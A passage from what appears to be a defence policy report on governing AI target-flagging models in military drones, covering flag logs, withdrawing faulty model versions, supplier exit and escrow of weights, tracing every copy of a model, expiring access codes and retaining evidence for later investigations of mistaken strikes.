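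A drone that can't transmit video may still be able to send the log entry for each flag, with a smaller image. If it sends this before a strike request goes out, the record will survive the loss of the aircraft.

### Taking a model out of service

In Britain, the duty holder and the Defence Safety Authority can each ground the drone, and the release authority can withdraw its release to service. These powers suit a faulty aircraft better than a faulty model, because grounding the drone would also take away the troops' camera when turning off the model's flags might be enough. An order should therefore specify the model version and what may continue without it.

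The Pentagon's AI principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They don't identify who gives the order, so each project should name someone who can give it without waiting for proof of a fault. Switching off a system's flags for a day is much easier to reverse than a strike.

Withdrawing a model also carries risks. Returning to the old version of the drone's model would end the false flags on cattle trucks but leave patrols without warning of caged launchers. Operators who have relied on flags for a year may also have become worse at searching video without them. The force should practise working without the model from time to time, as it would practise for the loss of a radio.

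#### When the supplier leaves

A supplier may go bankrupt, stop supporting an old model or refuse to continue. The Ministry of Defence tells projects to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. CSIS notes that this access depends on the supplier's cooperation, which may be missing when the ministry needs it most. CSIS recommends minimum notice periods, a successor named in advance, a right for the ministry to step in, and a neutral third party to hold copies of the training data, weights and settings.

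The ministry could test whether the stored copy is usable by asking another company to retrain the drone's model from the stored files before the supplier leaves. Without retraining, the model would keep running but gradually become less useful as the enemy changed its vehicles. The duty holder should set an end date for strike requests in advance, because there would be no obvious moment to stop during a slow decline.

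#### Finding every copy

It is harder to check that a model has been withdrawn than that a reactor has been shut down or an aircraft grounded. A reactor stays where it was built, and an aircraft has a serial number and an entry in a register, but anyone with access to a model file can copy it in minutes. The drone's model might be on 500 aircraft, an ally's computers, a training simulator and a batch of loitering munitions. Engineers may also have used it as the starting point for another model with a different name, which could have inherited the same problem with horseboxes.

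Even with a complete register, a withdrawal order would not reach every copy of a model at once. Zvook's engineers can upgrade its sensors remotely, but a drone at a jammed front-line position may not receive the order for days. A technician may later restore the withdrawn version from a backup because the new one won't load.

Access codes offer a partial remedy. The Ukrainian targeting system VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone without the code cannot use its targeting function. A force could also issue codes that work only with approved model versions and expire after a few weeks. If a drone missed a renewal, for example because its radio link was broken, its software could block strike requests but still show warnings to patrols. The codes would not control copies of the model that someone had moved to other software.

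When the force deletes a withdrawn model, it should keep one copy, along with the training records, test results and logs. Evidence of a mistaken strike may emerge only when the front moves or a family brings a claim years later, and investigators may need to run the old model on the original image to learn what the operator saw.
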